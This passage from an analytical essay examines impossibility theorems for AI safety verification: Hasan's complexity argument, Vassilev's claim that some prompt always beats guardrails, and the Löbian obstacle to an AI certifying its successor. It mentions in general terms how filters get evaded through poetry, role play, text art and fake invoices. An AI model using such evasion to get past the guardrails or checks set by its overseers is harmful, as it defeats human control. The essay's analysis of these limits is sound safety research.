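To see why, suppose T proved such a statement for n = 1,000,000. A program could then search through T's proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, and output the string *x* that the proof was about. Suppose the code for the search takes 10,000 bits. Writing down the number 1,000,000 takes about 20 more, so a program of roughly 10,020 bits outputs *x*. This contradicts T's proof that every program that outputs *x* is longer than 1,000,000 bits, which must be true because T is sound.

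Hasan concludes from this theorem that no fixed, sound verifier can certify all compliant cases whose complexity exceeds a given bound. This corollary doesn't follow from the theorem, though it would be a serious limit on safety verification if it were true.

The corollary is false for a policy that every string satisfies. A verifier can certify any string *x*, however complex, by the short argument that all strings comply and therefore *x* does. The theorem remains true, because T still can't prove that *x* is complex. Hasan's extra assumption, that compliant strings are common, also holds for this policy.

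A proof of "*x* complies and *x* is complex" is out of reach only because of the part about complexity, so it is a mistake to conclude that "*x* complies" has no proof either. A realistic policy might limit the load on a power line to 60 megawatts. If a record lists the load as 58, the proof of compliance compares the two numbers, and it doesn't have to mention the terabyte of random sensor noise that the record may also contain. The corollary fails for every policy that a program can decide case by case, provided T can verify the program's calculations.

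The corollary is true for some other policies. Suppose *x* contains a program, and the policy is that this program never deletes the archive. If a verifier could certify every safe program above some level of complexity, it would miss only finitely many, because only finitely many strings lie below that level. Adding those to a list would produce a verifier that certifies every safe program. The halting problem rules this out, so the limit for these policies does not come from the complexity of individual cases.

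Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof. Proof-carrying code, described in the previous section, shows that this can work well. But if the corollary were true, it would still apply to this approach. Hasan counts a case as certifiable when T contains a proof that it complies, so in an uncertifiable case the AI would have no such proof to attach.

### Is there always a prompt that gets through?

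A related argument has had more official support. Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that some prompt will always get past an AI's guardrails. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026. NIST, the US standards institute where Vassilev works, then announced a proof that "no finite set of guardrails" is universally robust against adversarial prompts.

The formal argument allows prompts of any length, so a policy forbids infinitely many of them, since anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text. A checker accepts only true statements that come with a proof it can verify. By the theorem, for every checker there is a truth it can never verify, and Vassilev concludes that every policy will miss some adversarial prompts.

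The true statement in the proof is "every algorithm that outputs *x* is longer than *n*", where *x* is a forbidden prompt. The contradiction is the same as in Hasan's theorem, and it concerns the complexity of *x*, not whether *x* is forbidden. A guardrail can block a prompt even if it can't prove that the prompt is complex.

A policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb" shows the gap. It forbids infinitely many prompts, as the argument requires, but one line of code can block them all and let every other prompt through. An attacker can still ask about explosives in other words. That would defeat the policy's purpose without violating the policy as written, so the fault would lie in the specification.

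Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept only prompts up to some maximum length. In one of the proof's two cases, the supposed truth is false for every forbidden prompt, so the checker's failure to verify it isn't a limitation.

The practical conclusion is still plausible for guardrails that have to interpret language. Vassilev's example is the request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could come from a historian, a student or a thief. Attackers can also disguise what they want with poetry, role play or pictures made of text characters. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which most individual attacks failed, but repeated attempts got nearly all the AI agents to break their rules. This is good evidence that such filters will keep failing, although it doesn't prove that every possible filter must.

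NIST reports three recommendations that would be sensible even without the theorem: searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails when one is found, and limiting the damage from attacks that succeed.

Vassilev applies the result to all AI systems and explicitly counts safety interlocks and approval procedures as guardrails. The argument doesn't cover a restriction on a finite list of action types. The £100 limit depends only on the amounts paid, not on the prompt, so an attacker may persuade the agent to pay the wrong supplier but can't make it exceed the limit.

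Suppose the owner adds a rule such as "pay only genuine invoices" and a language model decides which invoices are genuine. The payment limit would still hold, but clever wording could get a fake invoice past the new rule, as it can with other judgements about language.

### Can an AI prove that its successor is safe?

The remaining theorem concerns a system that reasons about its own logic. Let T be a consistent formal theory that can express basic arithmetic, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". Löb's theorem, from 1955, says:

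if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

In words, T can prove "if I can prove φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself, so that T proves that L is equivalent to (□L → φ). It goes as follows:

1. If T proves L, it proves (□L → φ). It also proves □L, since it can check its own proof. Together these give φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □φ.
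2. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. Combining the two, it proves □L → φ.
3. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore also □L.
4. From □L and step 2, T proves φ.

Let φ be the false statement 0 = 1. If T could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1. So a consistent theory can't prove that everything it proves is true.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, drew out the consequence for an AI that builds improved versions of itself. Suppose an AI that controls a hospital pump gives a dose only after proving in T that the dose is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows exactly the same rule. It doesn't know which doses the successor will choose, so the obvious way to justify the successor is to prove, for every dose *d*,

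□(d is safe) → d is safe.

Löb's theorem implies that T would then prove every dose safe, including a fatal one. If T is sound, it can't prove that, so the AI can't approve a successor as careful as itself, a problem called the *Löbian obstacle*.

Limiting the length of proofs doesn't by itself remove the obstacle. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a version of Löb's theorem for proof searches with a length limit. In its example, two copies of a program each search within that limit for a proof that the other will co-operate. If the limit is high enough, both find one, because each proof can rely on the same self-referential argument.

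One way round the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker theory. A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is sound, so the first AI can trust the second, and the second can trust a third that is weaker still. However, each generation can prove less than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) refers to two constructions of endless chains in which no agent falls below a chosen level. In some chains of this kind, each agent may be able to justify leaving its task to the next one, so that no agent ever does it.

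The same paper suggests keeping part of the system fixed. The AI could let a successor think but not act, or it could rewrite only certain parts of its own code. For the pump, the successor would propose doses and the old checker would keep checking the proofs. The first AI wouldn't have to trust the successor's reasoning, but this method could never improve the checker.

A third approach is to give up certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which expected-utility maximisers would keep their properties over time. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls probabilistic methods only a partial workaround, and proposes approximate trust over a limited period. Giving up certainty is a considerable drawback for safety,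 because a small chance of error can grow over many generations, and an optimiser may search for the cases where the trust is misplaced.

Other proposals restrict the logic or the task. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the obstacle, and offers two replacements that avoid it by dropping some usual assumptions. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) allows only a finite set of proposed changes and limits how long the system may evaluate them. These limits make checking possible but give no assurance about changes outside the set.

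Most of the designs in the earlier sections avoid the Löbian obstacle because people decide whether to trust the checker, and the AI doesn't have to prove it sound. When developers replace a checker, they can rely on reviews, tests or a proof in a stronger theory. The obstacle becomes serious if people leave that decision to the AI and require it to prove, in its own logic, that each new checker is as trustworthy as the last.

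### What each theorem leaves open

The theorems rule out different things, so the proposed ways around them differ. For Hasan and Vassilev, the table lists what their proofs establish, which is less than they conclude.

| Result | What it assumes | What it forbids | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | Arbitrary programs with no time limit, and a property of behaviour that only some of them have | An algorithm that judges every program correctly | A sound verifier that rejects some safe programs |
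| Pérez-Acle on safe programs | A sound verifier that relies on finite, checkable evidence | Certifying every safe program | Requiring acceptance only for programs written in a form that is easy to check |
| Alfonseca and colleagues | An AI that can simulate any program and has a harmful action | Predicting harm correctly in every case | Refusing harmful actions when the AI requests them, or leaving them out of the interface |
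| Hasan | A sound theory that can express complexity | Proving that a case is both compliant and highly complex | Proving only that the case is compliant |
| Vassilev | A sound checker and infinitely many forbidden prompts | Proving that certain prompts are highly complex | Any guardrail that doesn't need such a proof, including a limit on payments |
| Löb's theorem | A consistent theory that can express basic arithmetic | Proving within the theory that everything it proves is true | A fixed checker that people trust, a stronger theory, or trust short of certainty |
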